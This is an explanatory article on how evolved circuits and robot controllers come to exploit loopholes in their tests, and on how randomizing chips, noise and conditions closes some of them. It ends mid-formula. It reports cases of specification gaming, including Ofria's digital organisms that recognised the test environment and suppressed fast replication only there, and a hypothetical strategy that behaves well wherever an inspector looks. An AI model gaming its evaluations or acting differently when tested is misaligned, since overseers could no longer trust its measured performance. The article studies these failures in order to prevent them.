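# Domain randomization and robustness methods for evolved hardware: which loopholes each closes

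## Background: how an optimizer comes to depend on accidents of its tests

Domain randomization trains a robot controller, or some other automatically produced design, on many randomly varied versions of a test so that the result does not depend on the peculiarities of one version. The name became common with deep learning in the late 2010s, but Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, trace the practice back much further. In the 1990s, researchers who evolved circuits and robot controllers by computer, several of them at the University of Sussex, ran into designs that depended on the peculiarities of one test. They tried testing each circuit on several chips, adding noise to simulated sensors, and randomizing the parts of a simulation that had no counterpart in reality.

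An optimizer is any procedure that searches for designs with a high score. Because the score is its only guide, any optimizer can come to depend on accidents of its tests. Sometimes a feature of the test lets a candidate score well even though it can't do the intended task in use. Such a feature is called a *loophole*. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) observe in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, their collection of first-hand accounts from the field, that loopholes are often easier to reach than real solutions.

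### Evolution and reinforcement learning

Artificial evolution resembles animal breeding. A program keeps a *population* of candidate designs, each encoded as a *genotype*, usually a string of bits. It builds or simulates every candidate and gives it a score, its *fitness*, for how well it does the task. *Selection* then gives the fitter candidates more offspring in the next generation. *Mutation* changes some of the copied bits at random, and *crossover* joins part of one parent's string to part of another's. Nobody specifies how the design should work. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands saw this as the attraction in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, because evolution does not have to split a complex system into parts that barely interact, as human designers do.

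A *fitness evaluation* is the measurement that produces the score, and it may average several trials. Each trial has a *test condition*, such as a particular chip at a particular temperature, or a simulator with set values for friction and mass.

Reinforcement learning is another way to produce controllers. An agent follows a *policy*, a rule (now usually a neural network) for choosing actions from what it observes. After each action the agent receives a numerical *reward*, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the *return*, which in the simplest case is the sum of the rewards. Many tasks divide into *episodes*, such as one game or one trip through a maze. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes each episode as ending with a reset, either to a standard starting state or to one drawn from a standard distribution. The return plays the same role as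 fitness in evolution, so a loophole in the test can undermine both methods.

### Real chips and simulated robots

In evolved hardware, the candidate is a circuit, and the usual medium is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). An FPGA is a chip with a two-dimensional array of programmable blocks, joined by ready-made wires with switches between them. Configuration bits in the chip's memory determine what each block computes and which wires connect. An engineer normally describes the wanted behaviour in a specialised language, and software compiles the description into these bits (Boutros and Betz, 2023, *Field-Programmable Gate Array Architecture*). An evolutionary algorithm can instead use the bits directly as the genotype. Thompson, in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a chip whose internal connections all run one way. No setting of the bits could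 damage it, so the program could try any random string.

Thompson's work used *intrinsic* evolution, in which every candidate runs on a real chip and an electrical measurement determines its score. Extrinsic evolution scores a simulated circuit instead. Thompson and colleagues preferred the real chip partly because a detailed simulation of semiconductor physics often takes too much computing time. Their second reason, which bears more directly on loopholes, was that evolution on a real chip does not need the simplified model that engineers use to design digital logic. That model treats each transistor as a switch that is either on or off. Real transistors pass through intermediate states while they switch, so engineers add a clock, or some other means of coordination, to keep those transients from influencing the result. The model is valid only because the design suppresses whatever the model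 leaves out. When a circuit evolves on a real chip, nothing suppresses the transients, the exact delay of each gate or the coupling between neighbouring components, so the circuit can come to rely on any of them.

Thompson considered this an advantage because it allowed unusually small circuits, but he also noted that circuits "can become tailored too specifically to the exact conditions prevailing during evolution". Two chips of the same model differ slightly in their delays and capacitances, and both properties shift with temperature. The best-known case, discussed in the next section, is the circuit Thompson evolved to tell two tones apart.

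Simulation is attractive in robotics because trials on a real robot are slow and can damage it, while a modern simulator can run thousands of robots at once. But simulators are approximations, and the difference between how a controller behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the real world is called the *reality gap*. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey took up a warning from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought it nearly certain that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones.

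That has turned out too pessimistic. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists many successful transfers, including drone-racing policies that learned in simulation and beat human champions. But it also lists many things that simulators get wrong. Most simulators treat a robot's links as perfectly rigid, although real ones bend and vibrate. They typically reduce the contact between two surfaces to a few points with simplified friction. They rarely model the drop in a battery's voltage under load, which reduces the torque the motors can deliver. They also advance time in discrete steps, so small errors accumulate.

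Aljalbout and colleagues also use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments and "performance gap" for its effect on one policy π. The performance gap is |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the policy's expected return in simulation or in reality. One simulator can therefore have a small performance gap for one policy and a very large one for another. *20 Years of Reality Gap* (Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, 2017) gives figures for a four-legged robot. The fitness of the best individual found in simulation differed by more than 100% between simulation and reality. For high-scoring behaviours selected partly for predicted agreement with the real robot, the difference was under 10%, because the search now avoided behaviours that the simulator handled badly. An optimizer tends to move toward a simulator's errors wherever those errors raise the score, so a simulator that is accurate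 for ordinary behaviour may be badly wrong about the behaviour the optimizer selects.

### Three kinds of loophole

Varying the tests can expose some loopholes but not others. A *condition-specific detail* is an exploitable feature present in some test conditions and absent in others, such as one chip's unusually slow gate. A circuit that relies on that gate will probably score worse on a second chip, so selection works against the circuit once the score includes the second chip.

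A *shared artefact* is present in every test condition but absent in use. Lehman and colleagues describe several. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to swim. The simulator's simple numerical integration was inaccurate for fast movements, and creatures evolved that twitched small body parts to gain speed from the errors. Varying their starting positions would hardly have helped, because the same integrator ran in every trial. Robert Feldt evolved control software for the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier, and nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They produced forces too large for the program to store, so the number rolled over to zero, which counted as a gentle stop. The solutions scored well even with heavy bombers, so varying the aircraft did not expose the error. In a later experiment by Nick Cheney and co-workers on soft-bodied robots, the simulator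 used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, so a candidate's own shape determined how accurately it was tested. Bodies of only a few cells evolved that sank into the ground between one long step and the next, and the force that pushed them out again drove them along.

A *scoring flaw* is an error in the score that rewards the wrong behaviour even when the physics is right. When Sims scored land creatures on their average speed over ten simulated seconds, tall rigid bodies evolved that fell over, as a real tower would. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before the measurement began. Lehman and colleagues report a similar case with GenProg, a system that evolves repairs to faulty programs. GenProg had to repair a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. It produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted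 as sorted. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* points out that a chess agent rewarded for taking pieces may find a way to take them but lose the game.

Measuring equipment can also distort the score. In Thompson's experiment, small frequency-dependent effects in the device that averaged the output voltage gave a nonzero score to circuits that merely copied their input to their output. Thompson corrected for this with two calibration constants, chosen so that such circuits would score zero.

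One trial in the real world would expose a shared artefact, since a twitching swimmer does not move forward in real water. A scoring flaw can survive that trial, because a real tower also earns its speed score as it falls, and the gap between simulated and real performance may be close to zero. Finding such a flaw requires watching the behaviour or measuring success independently. Peter Krcah, who bred simulated creatures to jump, had already rewritten the score once to stop tall static bodies from winning. Some creatures then improved their score nearly tenfold, and only direct observation showed that they were long poles turning somersaults.

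Whether a feature counts as a shared artefact or a condition-specific detail depends on what the experimenter varies. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, in another case that Lehman and colleagues collected, wanted to evolve networks that could learn during their lifetime which objects were food and which were poison. They randomized the edibility of each object every generation so that evolution could not build the answer in, but food and poison always alternated. The networks that evolved had almost no connections, ignored the objects and reversed their most recent reward. The alternation was a shared artefact until the researchers shuffled the order, which stopped the trick from working. The fix was simple, but they needed a close analysis of the networks to learn what to shuffle.

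### An invented example with three strategies

A made-up example shows what averaging and worst-case scoring can do. Strategy A relies on regularities that hold everywhere, and scores 0.8 under every test condition. Strategy B relies on an accident, and scores 1.0 where the accident holds and 0.1 where it does not. Let p be the fraction of test conditions in which the accident holds.

Suppose strategy A scores 0.8 in every condition, while strategy B scores 1.0 where the accident holds and 0.1 where it does not. In a single test condition where the accident holds, B wins by 1.0 to 0.8, and its weakness does not show in the scores. If the accident holds in a fraction p of the conditions, B averages 1.0 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p), which is 0.1 + 0.9p, so A has the higher average when p is below 7/9, or about 0.78. Scoring each strategy by its worst condition is stricter. B's worst score is 0.1 if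 even one condition lacks the accident, so A wins whenever p is below 1. At p = 1 the accident is a shared artefact, and B scores 1.0 on every test and ranks above A by either average or worst score. A scoring flaw that appears in every test has the same effect.

| Strategy | Accident holds | Accident absent | Average | Worst case, for p between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
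| B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9p | 0.1 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.2p | 0.8 |

An experimenter tests on a sample of the possible conditions, and small samples are risky. If p = 0.5 and two conditions are chosen at random, the accident holds in both a quarter of the time, and B then wins on both the average and the worst case. With ten conditions, B has the higher average only if the accident holds in at least eight, which happens about 5% of the time. B wins on the worst case only if the accident holds in all ten, which happens about one time in a thousand.

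Strategy C detects which condition it is in, then plays B where the accident holds and A elsewhere. It averages 0.8 + 0.2p, which beats A for any p above zero, and its worst case equals A's for any p below 1. Varying the conditions has removed B as a standalone strategy, but C still uses the exploit where the accident holds.

Wide variation does make C harder to sustain. Suppose that C's detector misfires in a fraction e of the conditions without the accident, so that C behaves like B there and scores 0.1. C then beats A on average only if 0.2p is greater than 0.7e(1 − p). At p = 0.5, the detector can misfire in about 28% of those conditions and C will still beat A. At p = 0.05, the limit is about 1.5%.

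C is harmless in use if the score measures the real task and the detector keeps working. If the accident is a real property of some chips, C is a design that adapts to its chip. If the accident never occurs outside the tests and the detector registers its absence, C performs exactly like A. But selection shaped the detector only under test conditions, so a cue that accompanied the accident in every test may appear in use without it. If that happens in a fraction e of cases, C scores 0.8 − 0.7e in use. At e = 0.2 this is 0.66, which is worse than A. C is also harmful if the 1.0 comes from a scoring flaw that persists in use, because C will continue to exploit the flaw instead of doing the task. An inspector who looked only at conditions without the flaw would see C behave exactly like A.

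Charles Ofria encountered a real case similar to strategy C, in which organisms changed their behavior under test and performed worse. Ofria wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving faster replication. After every mutation, the system measured the mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the normal environment. This only partly helped, because some organisms evolved to perform the rate-boosting tasks only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally tracked replication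 rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

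## Circuits evolved on one chip and on several, from 1996

Thompson's tone discriminator had one input and one output. The output had to hold one voltage while the input was a 1 kHz square wave and another while it was a 10 kHz square wave. A circuit like this could decode binary data sent over a telephone line as two frequencies, but Thompson chose the task mainly as a first step towards pattern recognition and signal processing. Nobody had evolved an FPGA configuration directly on a chip before. The finished circuit worked, and Thompson then heated, cooled and moved it to test how far it depended on the conditions in which it had evolved.

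### How the circuit evolved

The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, an array of 64 by 64 cells. Thompson let the evolutionary algorithm configure a corner of 10 by 10 cells and set the rest to constant values. Each cell could compute a simple logic function of its four neighbours' signals and also pass a neighbour's signal straight through. Each cell took 18 configuration bits, so the genotype was 1,800 bits long.

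Thompson supplied no clock and no timing components outside the chip. A clock would have made the task easy, because the circuit could have counted ticks during each cycle of the tone. A signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, but one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond. The circuit therefore had to measure times about five orders of magnitude longer than its parts' delays, and many people expected the attempt to fail.

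The population of 50 started as random strings. Each generation kept the best circuit unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 mutated bits per string. To score a candidate, the program reset the chip, loaded the 1,800 bits and played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in an order reshuffled each time. The reset cleared anything an earlier candidate had left behind. The shuffling kept circuits from scoring well by switching their output on a fixed schedule.

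Apart from the calibration constants, the score was the absolute difference between the average output voltage during the 1 kHz tones and the average during the 10 kHz tones. This rewarded very small improvements. Thompson's earlier attempts, which scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, had failed.

None of the 50 random circuits could do the task. The best one held a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. After 220 generations the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output, and by generation 1,100 its output stayed almost perfectly high during the 1 kHz tone and only then. By generation 2,800 the two output levels had swapped. This didn't affect the score, which ignored the sign of the difference between them. The last visible errors disappeared at around generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped at about 5,000.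 At five seconds per test, the run took two to three weeks.

### What the circuit depended on

To find the working parts, Thompson traced every wired path that could lead to the output and set aside the cells and wires on none of them, about half of the circuit. A program then tried fixing each cell's output in turn at a constant 0 or 1, and left it fixed if the score did not fall. This left 32 working cells. But some of the cells that had to stay free had no wired path to the output. Fixing one in the top-left corner caused stray pulses or a slight delay. Fixing another, at the bottom right, badly degraded the circuit, even though no other cell took that cell's function as an input. Thompson thought such cells probably affected their immediate neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

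An idea like this is hard to check on an FPGA because test equipment can reach only a small part of the chip, as Thompson's Sussex colleague Paul Layzell (1998) pointed out in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*. Thompson and Layzell nevertheless found that whenever the tone discriminator's input went high, the circuit became static within a few tens of nanoseconds and stayed static until the input dropped. Within 200 nanoseconds of the drop, the output was correct for the length of the pulse that had just ended. Something on the chip had therefore registered the pulse's length while none of the gates was switching.

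Thompson and Layzell measured the power consumption, routed internal signals to outside pins and built a detector for very short pulses, but found no hidden activity. Neither a digital simulation of the circuit nor a copy they built from separate chips ever told the tones apart. They guessed that some unidentified stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse. They had a better explanation for the cells without a wired path, which lay on or beside the routes of a few signals whose delays had to be just right. Changing those delays in a simulation caused similar faults.

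If the guess about the capacitance is right, the circuit probably relied on a property of every XC6216 as well as on the exact delays of one chip. That would fit Thompson and Layzell's finding that the circuit performed worse on a second XC6216 but still worked. Testing candidates on several XC6216s would select against reliance on one chip's delays, but not against reliance on the capacitance, which all XC6216s would share. Relying on the capacitance does no harm as long as the circuit only runs on an XC6216, but it would prevent the circuit from being moved to another kind of chip.

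### Changing the temperature and the position

During evolution the chip's case stayed within about 5°C of 31.2°C. At 31.2°C the finished circuit distinguished the 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones with a comfortable margin, since its output was steadily low for any input below 1.6 kHz and steadily high for any input above 4.5 kHz. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. At 43.0°C the output dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time during the 10 kHz tone, and at 23.5°C it jumped to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time during the 1 kHz tone.

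Both faults occurred because the circuit could keep time only by the natural behaviour of its components, which shifts with temperature. Heating therefore raised the frequency dividing "low tone" from "high tone", and cooling lowered it. The 43.0°C test was about 7°C above the range the population had been exposed to, and the 23.5°C test was less than 3°C below it.

Inside that range the circuit worked perfectly, and Thompson took this as a sign that a population becomes tolerant of whatever variation it is exposed to during evolution. The evidence is weak because Thompson had no comparison run at a constant temperature, and a circuit with such a wide margin might have tolerated ten degrees of variation anyway.

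Thompson also loaded the whole final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best in the old region lost about 7% of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations in the new region, the population had a perfect circuit again. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original region, the previous best circuit again did worse, but another member performed perfectly.

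The move back shows that the 100 extra generations had specialised the best circuit to the new region rather than making it more general. Recovery was quick because the population contained slightly different circuits suited to slightly different silicon. That variety doesn't help an engineer who needs one configuration to ship on thousands of chips. Testing in one region and then in another will not produce such a configuration, because selection favours whatever works in the current region. Each candidate has to be tested under all the conditions before it is scored.

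### Scoring each candidate on several chips at once

Thompson proposed testing each candidate circuit on about ten XC6216 chips from separate manufacturing batches, so that the chips would differ as much as possible. Electric heat pumps would hold them at different temperatures, and their supply voltages would cover the permitted range. Each candidate would run on all the chips at the same time, so evolution would take no longer than on one chip. Its score would depend on its performance under all these conditions. Thompson was not certain the method would work, since ten chips cannot cover every combination of conditions, but thought it might make generalising easier for evolution than specialising.

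Thompson tried a version of this plan in 1998. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, describe how he first listed factors that could affect the tone discriminator, including temperature, power supply, variations in fabrication, the chip's packaging, the surrounding electronics, the electrical load on the output and the circuit's position on the chip. The permitted ranges of these factors together form the *operational envelope*. Thompson then evolved the final population of the earlier experiment further on five different FPGAs held at the limits of the envelope.

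Testing at the limits makes sense if a circuit's behaviour drifts steadily in one direction, as the tone discriminator's dividing frequency did with temperature, because a circuit that works at both extremes will then also work between them. But a circuit could still fail at an intermediate combination of conditions that no chip in the test represents.

Gordon and Bentley report that a level of robustness evolved in four out of five cases. They do not specify whether a case is a chip or a run, or how well the circuits tolerated conditions that the five chips did not cover. The result is still encouraging, because Thompson had started from a population that had specialised in one corner of one chip for 5,000 generations.

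Thompson and Layzell went further in 2000. Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, a set of lecture slides about the experiment, give the details of the scoring. The task and the 10 by 10 corner were the same as before, but each candidate now ran on four FPGAs simultaneously. The score on chip c was

E_c = (1/2T) |Σ i_c(t) over the 1 kHz tones − Σ i_c(t) over the 10 kHz tones| − P_c

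where T is the number of tones and i_c(t) is the measured output during tone t. The penalty was

P_c = (w/2T) Σ max(R_c(t) − 1, 0)

Here R_c(t) is the number of times the output switched during tone t, and w is the penalty weight. One switch per tone carried no penalty, since the output has to change when the tone changes. The candidate's overall fitness was the lowest of its four chip scores, F = min(E_1, E_2, E_3, E_4).

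This is worst-case scoring, so a circuit could not make up for failure on one chip by doing well on the others. But progress on any chip except the worst does not raise the score, so a search has less information to work with.

The search was also simpler than in 1996. According to Silva and Floriano, Thompson and Layzell kept only one circuit at a time. At each step, the program made three random changes to the circuit's cell settings, tested the result on the four chips, and undid the changes if the score fell.

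Thompson and Layzell also provided a clock, which Gordon and Bentley describe as a 6 MHz signal that the circuit could use or ignore. Silva and Floriano add that each cell could separately be synchronised to it or not. A 6 MHz clock ticks about 3,000 times during half a cycle of the 1 kHz tone and about 300 times during half a cycle of the 10 kHz tone. Unlike the 1996 circuit, this one could therefore use a measure of time that did not depend on the temperature of the chip's own gates.

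The evolved circuit used the clock. Silva and Floriano say it worked almost perfectly and withstood temperature changes, but they give no figures for chips or temperatures outside the tests. They add that nobody could explain exactly how it worked.

Thompson and Layzell simulated the circuit with a standard digital simulator, and Gordon and Bentley report that the simulated circuit behaved exactly like the real one. The simulator modelled neither the stray capacitances of the XC6216 nor any coupling between cells except through wires. The circuit therefore needed neither, whereas the 1996 circuit had failed the same kind of test. Agreement among the four chips could not have shown this, because all four were physical FPGAs with similar stray effects.

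Gordon and Bentley also mention many transient signals in the simulation, which human designers would normally avoid. Thompson concluded that evolution can find circuits that no human design method would produce but that are still digital, and so as portable as ordinary designs.

How much of this success came from using four chips is uncertain, because between 1996 and 2000 Thompson also changed the way the scores were combined, the search procedure and the availability of a clock. A single-chip run with the clock might also have produced a circuit with good temperature tolerance. But using the clock was optional, and a circuit that instead timed the tones by incidental physical properties of a chip would have risked a low score on at least one of the four. The most likely explanation is that testing on four chips favored circuits with a stable time reference, which the clock provided.

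### Restricting the circuits instead

Other groups made circuits portable without testing them on many chips. Researchers at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, evolved logic circuits in a simulator for a simple programmable chip. Gordon and Bentley explain that the researchers allowed no feedback, so a gate's output could never return to its own input. The final output of such a circuit does not depend on which gate is faster, so it is the same in the simulator and on any working chip of that type. This closes the timing loophole completely, which testing on a sample of chips cannot do. But banning feedback would also have ruled out Thompson's tone discriminator, which had many feedback loops.

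Another approach is to evolve different circuits for different conditions. The engineering magazine Tech Briefs described an AND gate that engineers had evolved for 27°C. An AND gate should output 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, but this one gave an increasingly strong false response as they heated it towards 180°C, so they evolved a new gate for 180°C. To cover a very wide temperature range, they proposed evolving a number of circuits, each for a small part of it. Each circuit can then depend on the temperatures in its own part, but whatever selects the right circuit has to work across the whole range.

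### The 2021 replication

Work like Thompson's nearly stopped when Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, which included the XC6216. Xilinx had published what each configuration bit did, but manufacturers of later chips kept this secret and often encrypted the bits. By 2015, hobbyists had worked out the configuration format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used this chip to repeat some of the early experiments.

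They first measured how much supposedly identical chips differ. They designed by hand an oscillator that passed a signal through every block of the chip's central column in turn, and loaded it onto four iCE40 chips in the same room at 20°C. It ran at 9.503, 9.912, 9.538 and 9.365 MHz. The fastest chip was nearly 6% faster than the slowest, so a circuit that depends on exact delays could easily fail when moved to another chip.

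Whitley and colleagues then evolved their own oscillator, without a clock, on 96 logic blocks of one chip. The score was 1/|f − n|, where f was the target number of pulses per second and n was the number a microcontroller counted in one second. The population reached the target within 100 generations. They then loaded the best circuit onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third oscillated at 30 kHz, give or take 5 kHz, far from the evolved frequency.

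Temperature also affected the circuit. When Whitley and colleagues heated the original chip to about 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output fell to 0 volts. It returned to normal as the chip cooled. After the chip was refrigerated at about 7°C, the circuit produced no output for several minutes, until the chip had warmed to near its usual temperature.

These failures are far more severe than the 7% loss Thompson saw within one chip, but the two results are not directly comparable. Whitley's group moved an oscillator, whose frequency depends on its delays, to other chips. Thompson's tone discriminator only needed a dividing line somewhere between two widely separated tones. Whitley's group also tested just one evolved circuit on other chips, and its frequency varied by as much as 100 Hz even on the chip it evolved on. The experiment confirms that modern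 chips still differ enough to break an evolved circuit, but it cannot show how often this happens.

Whitley and colleagues did not try to solve the problem by using the Evolvatron, Thompson's multi-chip apparatus of 1998. They report that loading a configuration took about 3.5 seconds and that they could not shorten the search by dividing the candidates among several chips, because a candidate's score would then depend partly on which chip it ran on. Running every candidate on every chip avoids this bias, but then ten chips test no more candidates per hour than one. When they published the work, the group was trying to evolve the tone discriminator again on the new hardware.

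### What all the chips share

Chips on the same bench have the same surroundings. When Jon Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, one of their circuits picked up radio signals from nearby equipment and used those instead of generating an oscillation. A second copy of the hardware beside the first would probably have received the same signals, and the circuit would have passed a test on both. Whitley and colleagues list temperature, humidity and the proximity of FM radio stations among the conditions that early evolved circuits came to depend on.

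Thompson's operational envelope included the surrounding electronics, so in principle his method covered varying them, but an experimenter must suspect that a factor matters before varying it. Temperature and voltage are on every chip's data sheet, but a radio signal from a neighbouring computer is easy to overlook until a circuit depends on it. Moving the apparatus to another building or putting it in a shielded box would expose the dependence.

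A simulator also lacks the radio signals, as well as the stray physics of any real chip. Adrian Stoica and colleagues made use of this after they evolved networks of transistors on real hardware and found that some did not work in simulation. Gordon and Bentley describe their solution, *mixtrinsic* evolution, which tests some of the circuits in each generation on the chip (intrinsic testing) and the others in the simulator (extrinsic testing). A single circuit may be tested in only one of the two, but its descendants will sooner or later be tested in both, so a design that works in only one is unlikely to last.

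Mixing simulated and physical tests also catches circuits that exploit the simulator. John Koza and co-workers evolved many analogue circuits in the SPICE simulator but, according to Gordon and Bentley, could not build them because the simulator allowed behaviours such as extremely high currents. Such circuits would have scored badly as soon as they were tested on a real chip.

Mixtrinsic evolution also removes circuits that use physical effects the simulator does not model, so it would have eliminated the 1996 tone discriminator. This suits an engineer who wants a portable product, but a researcher looking for unusually small circuits would lose the most interesting ones. Stoica and colleagues suggested that such a researcher could reverse the rule and reward circuits that behave differently on the chip and in simulation.

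Testing a circuit on both a chip and a simulator does not necessarily vary its inputs, and a circuit that works across operating conditions may still fail on new inputs. Julian Miller and Peter Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, using only some of the 64 possible input combinations in each test. Gordon and Bentley report that no general multiplier evolved, even when Miller and Thomson drew a new random set of inputs every generation.

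The difference is probably in how well a circuit's result on one test predicts its result on another. A circuit that works at 20°C and at 40°C will often work at 30°C, because its physics changes gradually with temperature. But a logic circuit that multiplies 3 by 5 correctly is not much more likely to multiply 6 by 7 correctly. Varying the test conditions therefore works best when the untested cases resemble the tested ones.

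All the tests also use the same score, so more chips would not have exposed the flaw in how Whitley and colleagues scored their evolved oscillator. The score depended only on the number of pulses in one second. On an oscilloscope, the circuit's voltage stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals, and the microcontroller counted a pulse each time the voltage came back up. A circuit with the right number of irregular dips therefore got a perfect score. Whitley and colleagues suggest that one second may have been too short a test to enforce a steady rhythm. A score that also measured the gaps between pulses would have revealed the irregular timing on a single chip.

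## Adding noise to the evaluation, 1995 to 2002

A simulated robot's sensors and motors have no noise unless a programmer adds it, and a controller can come to depend on its absence. In 1992 Husbands and Harvey recommended giving simulated robots the same amount of noise as real ones. They also thought that more noise than that might help, because a controller that tolerated it might also tolerate the simulator's other errors. Jakobi and colleagues tested both suggestions in 1995.

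### Three noise levels for one robot

They used the Khepera, a cylindrical robot 5.8 cm across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors, which can also measure ambient light. They wrote equations for its movement and sensor readings, then set the constants from measurements on the real robot. For example, they simulated an infrared sensor's reading as a sum over ten rays, where each ray's contribution depended on its angle and the inverse square of its distance to the nearest object. They acknowledged that the Khepera is probably far easier to simulate accurately than many other robots.

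In the obstacle-avoidance task, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a 50 cm square arena containing four cardboard cylinders. Its score was V(1 − √D), where V is the normalised sum of the wheel speeds and D is the absolute value of the summed differences between the left and right wheel speeds. Left and right turns cancel out in D, so a robot that always turns the same way loses points. In the light-seeking task, the robot started at one end of a larger arena with a 60-watt desk lamp at the other. Its score was the reciprocal of the summed squares of its distance from the lamp at each time step.

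The controllers were small neural networks. Each run began with 64 random networks and used 1,000 fitness evaluations, each consisting of two trials of 20 simulated seconds. Some runs had no noise. Others had roughly Gaussian noise on the sensors and motors, with either the standard deviation measured on the real robot or double that. There were five runs for each combination of noise level and task, 30 in all. Jakobi and colleagues then loaded the evolved networks onto the real Khepera and scored each one out of ten twice, once for the quality of its behaviour in simulation and once for how closely its real behaviour matched the simulation.

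| Noise in simulation | Avoidance: quality | Avoidance: correspondence | Light seeking: quality | Light seeking: correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured noise level had the best average in every column. However, the marks were subjective, each average covers five controllers, and individual marks overlap between noise levels. One light seeker evolved without noise got 8 for correspondence, while two evolved with the measured noise got 6. Measured noise still had the highest average correspondence in both tasks, by 1.2 marks in obstacle avoidance and 2.2 in light seeking, which makes a chance result less likely. The results give little support for using more noise than was measured, since double noise did slightly better than no noise in one task and slightly worse in the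 other. Jakobi and colleagues called their support for that idea inconclusive.

Noise also affected how well the networks performed in simulation. Without it, evolution tended to produce "hit or miss" strategies, which scored very well from some starting positions and very badly from others. With only two trials per evaluation, such a strategy could easily get two good starts. Noise made these strategies fail more often. But at double noise, the same network could get very different scores in two otherwise identical evaluations, which made it harder for selection to pick out the better networks.

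### Two controllers that depended on the wrong noise level

One obstacle avoider evolved without noise always turned exactly ninety degrees. In simulation this took it around the arena indefinitely, and it scored well. The network was blind on one side, but this did not lower its score as long as the route repeated perfectly. The real Khepera never responds in exactly the same way twice, so its turns were never exactly ninety degrees. The robot could not settle into the repeating route and ended up hitting objects.

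A light seeker evolved with double noise failed for the opposite reason, because it depended on the extra noise. It had a light sensor on each side, and each sensor drove the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors received only a little light. The network divided each sensor's range into bands and got no positive input from readings in the lowest one. With little noise, the two readings were never above that band at the same time, so the wheels never drove forward together. In the double-noise simulation, random fluctuations occasionally pushed both readings above it at once, and the robot moved towards the lamp.

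This controller scored 7 for its behaviour in simulation and 2 for correspondence. On the real robot it jittered from side to side, approached the light very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

A controller can exploit random noise without predicting any particular value. The light seeker relied only on large upward fluctuations continuing to occur, and they did in every trial of the double-noise runs. The individual values varied, but their spread was the same throughout, so the spread was a shared artefact. The complete absence of noise was also a shared artefact, and the ninety-degree turner relied on it. Jakobi later addressed this by varying the noise between trials as well as within them.

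### Noise that several sensors share

The form of the noise matters as well as its amount. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, noted that simulators usually gave each sensor independent noise, and tested whether real sensors behaved that way. Meeden placed two light sensors an inch apart, each with its own controller board and battery, and recorded them every second for a minute. The correlation between their readings was 5% with a 75-watt bulb one foot away, 85% with the bulb two feet away, and 98% in a darkened room.

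Correlation between the noise in two sensors changes how much noise remains when a controller combines their readings. Suppose that each sensor has noise of variance σ² and that the correlation between the two noises is ρ. The noise in their average then has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2, and the noise in their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). If the noise is independent, averaging halves the variance and subtracting doubles it. At ρ = 0.85, averaging leaves 0.925σ², while subtracting leaves only 0.3σ². A controller evolved with independent noise could therefore combine its sensor readings in a way that works poorly on the real robot.

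Meeden evolved networks that kept a simulated Khepera turned towards a light, then transferred the best network to the real robot and continued evolution there. One set of runs used 5% independent noise, and another used 2% independent noise plus 3% shared by all the light sensors. Performance fell sharply on transfer in both sets, with no statistically significant difference between them. After further evolution on the real robot, the networks that had started with shared noise averaged 0.795 and the others 0.763, a significant difference. With 10% noise in total, the two noise models performed similarly.

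The gain is small, and it appeared only after extra training on the real robot. But Meeden's sensor readings show that independent noise can be wrong even when its amount is right. Adding more of it does not remove the false regularity that the sensors fluctuate independently. This complicates the advice, which Meeden repeats from earlier work, that too much noise is better than too little because learning algorithms may exploit spurious regularities. The double-noise light seeker had also already shown that extra noise can itself be exploited.

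### Circuits built from noisy gates

In 2001 Julian Miller and Morten Hartmann applied noise to simulated logic circuits. Their basic component was a multiplexer, a gate with two data inputs, a and b, and a control input, c. It passes on a when c is 0 and b when c is 1. Miller and Hartmann, in *Untidy Evolution*, define a "messy" version with the output

y = a(1 − c) + bc + mr

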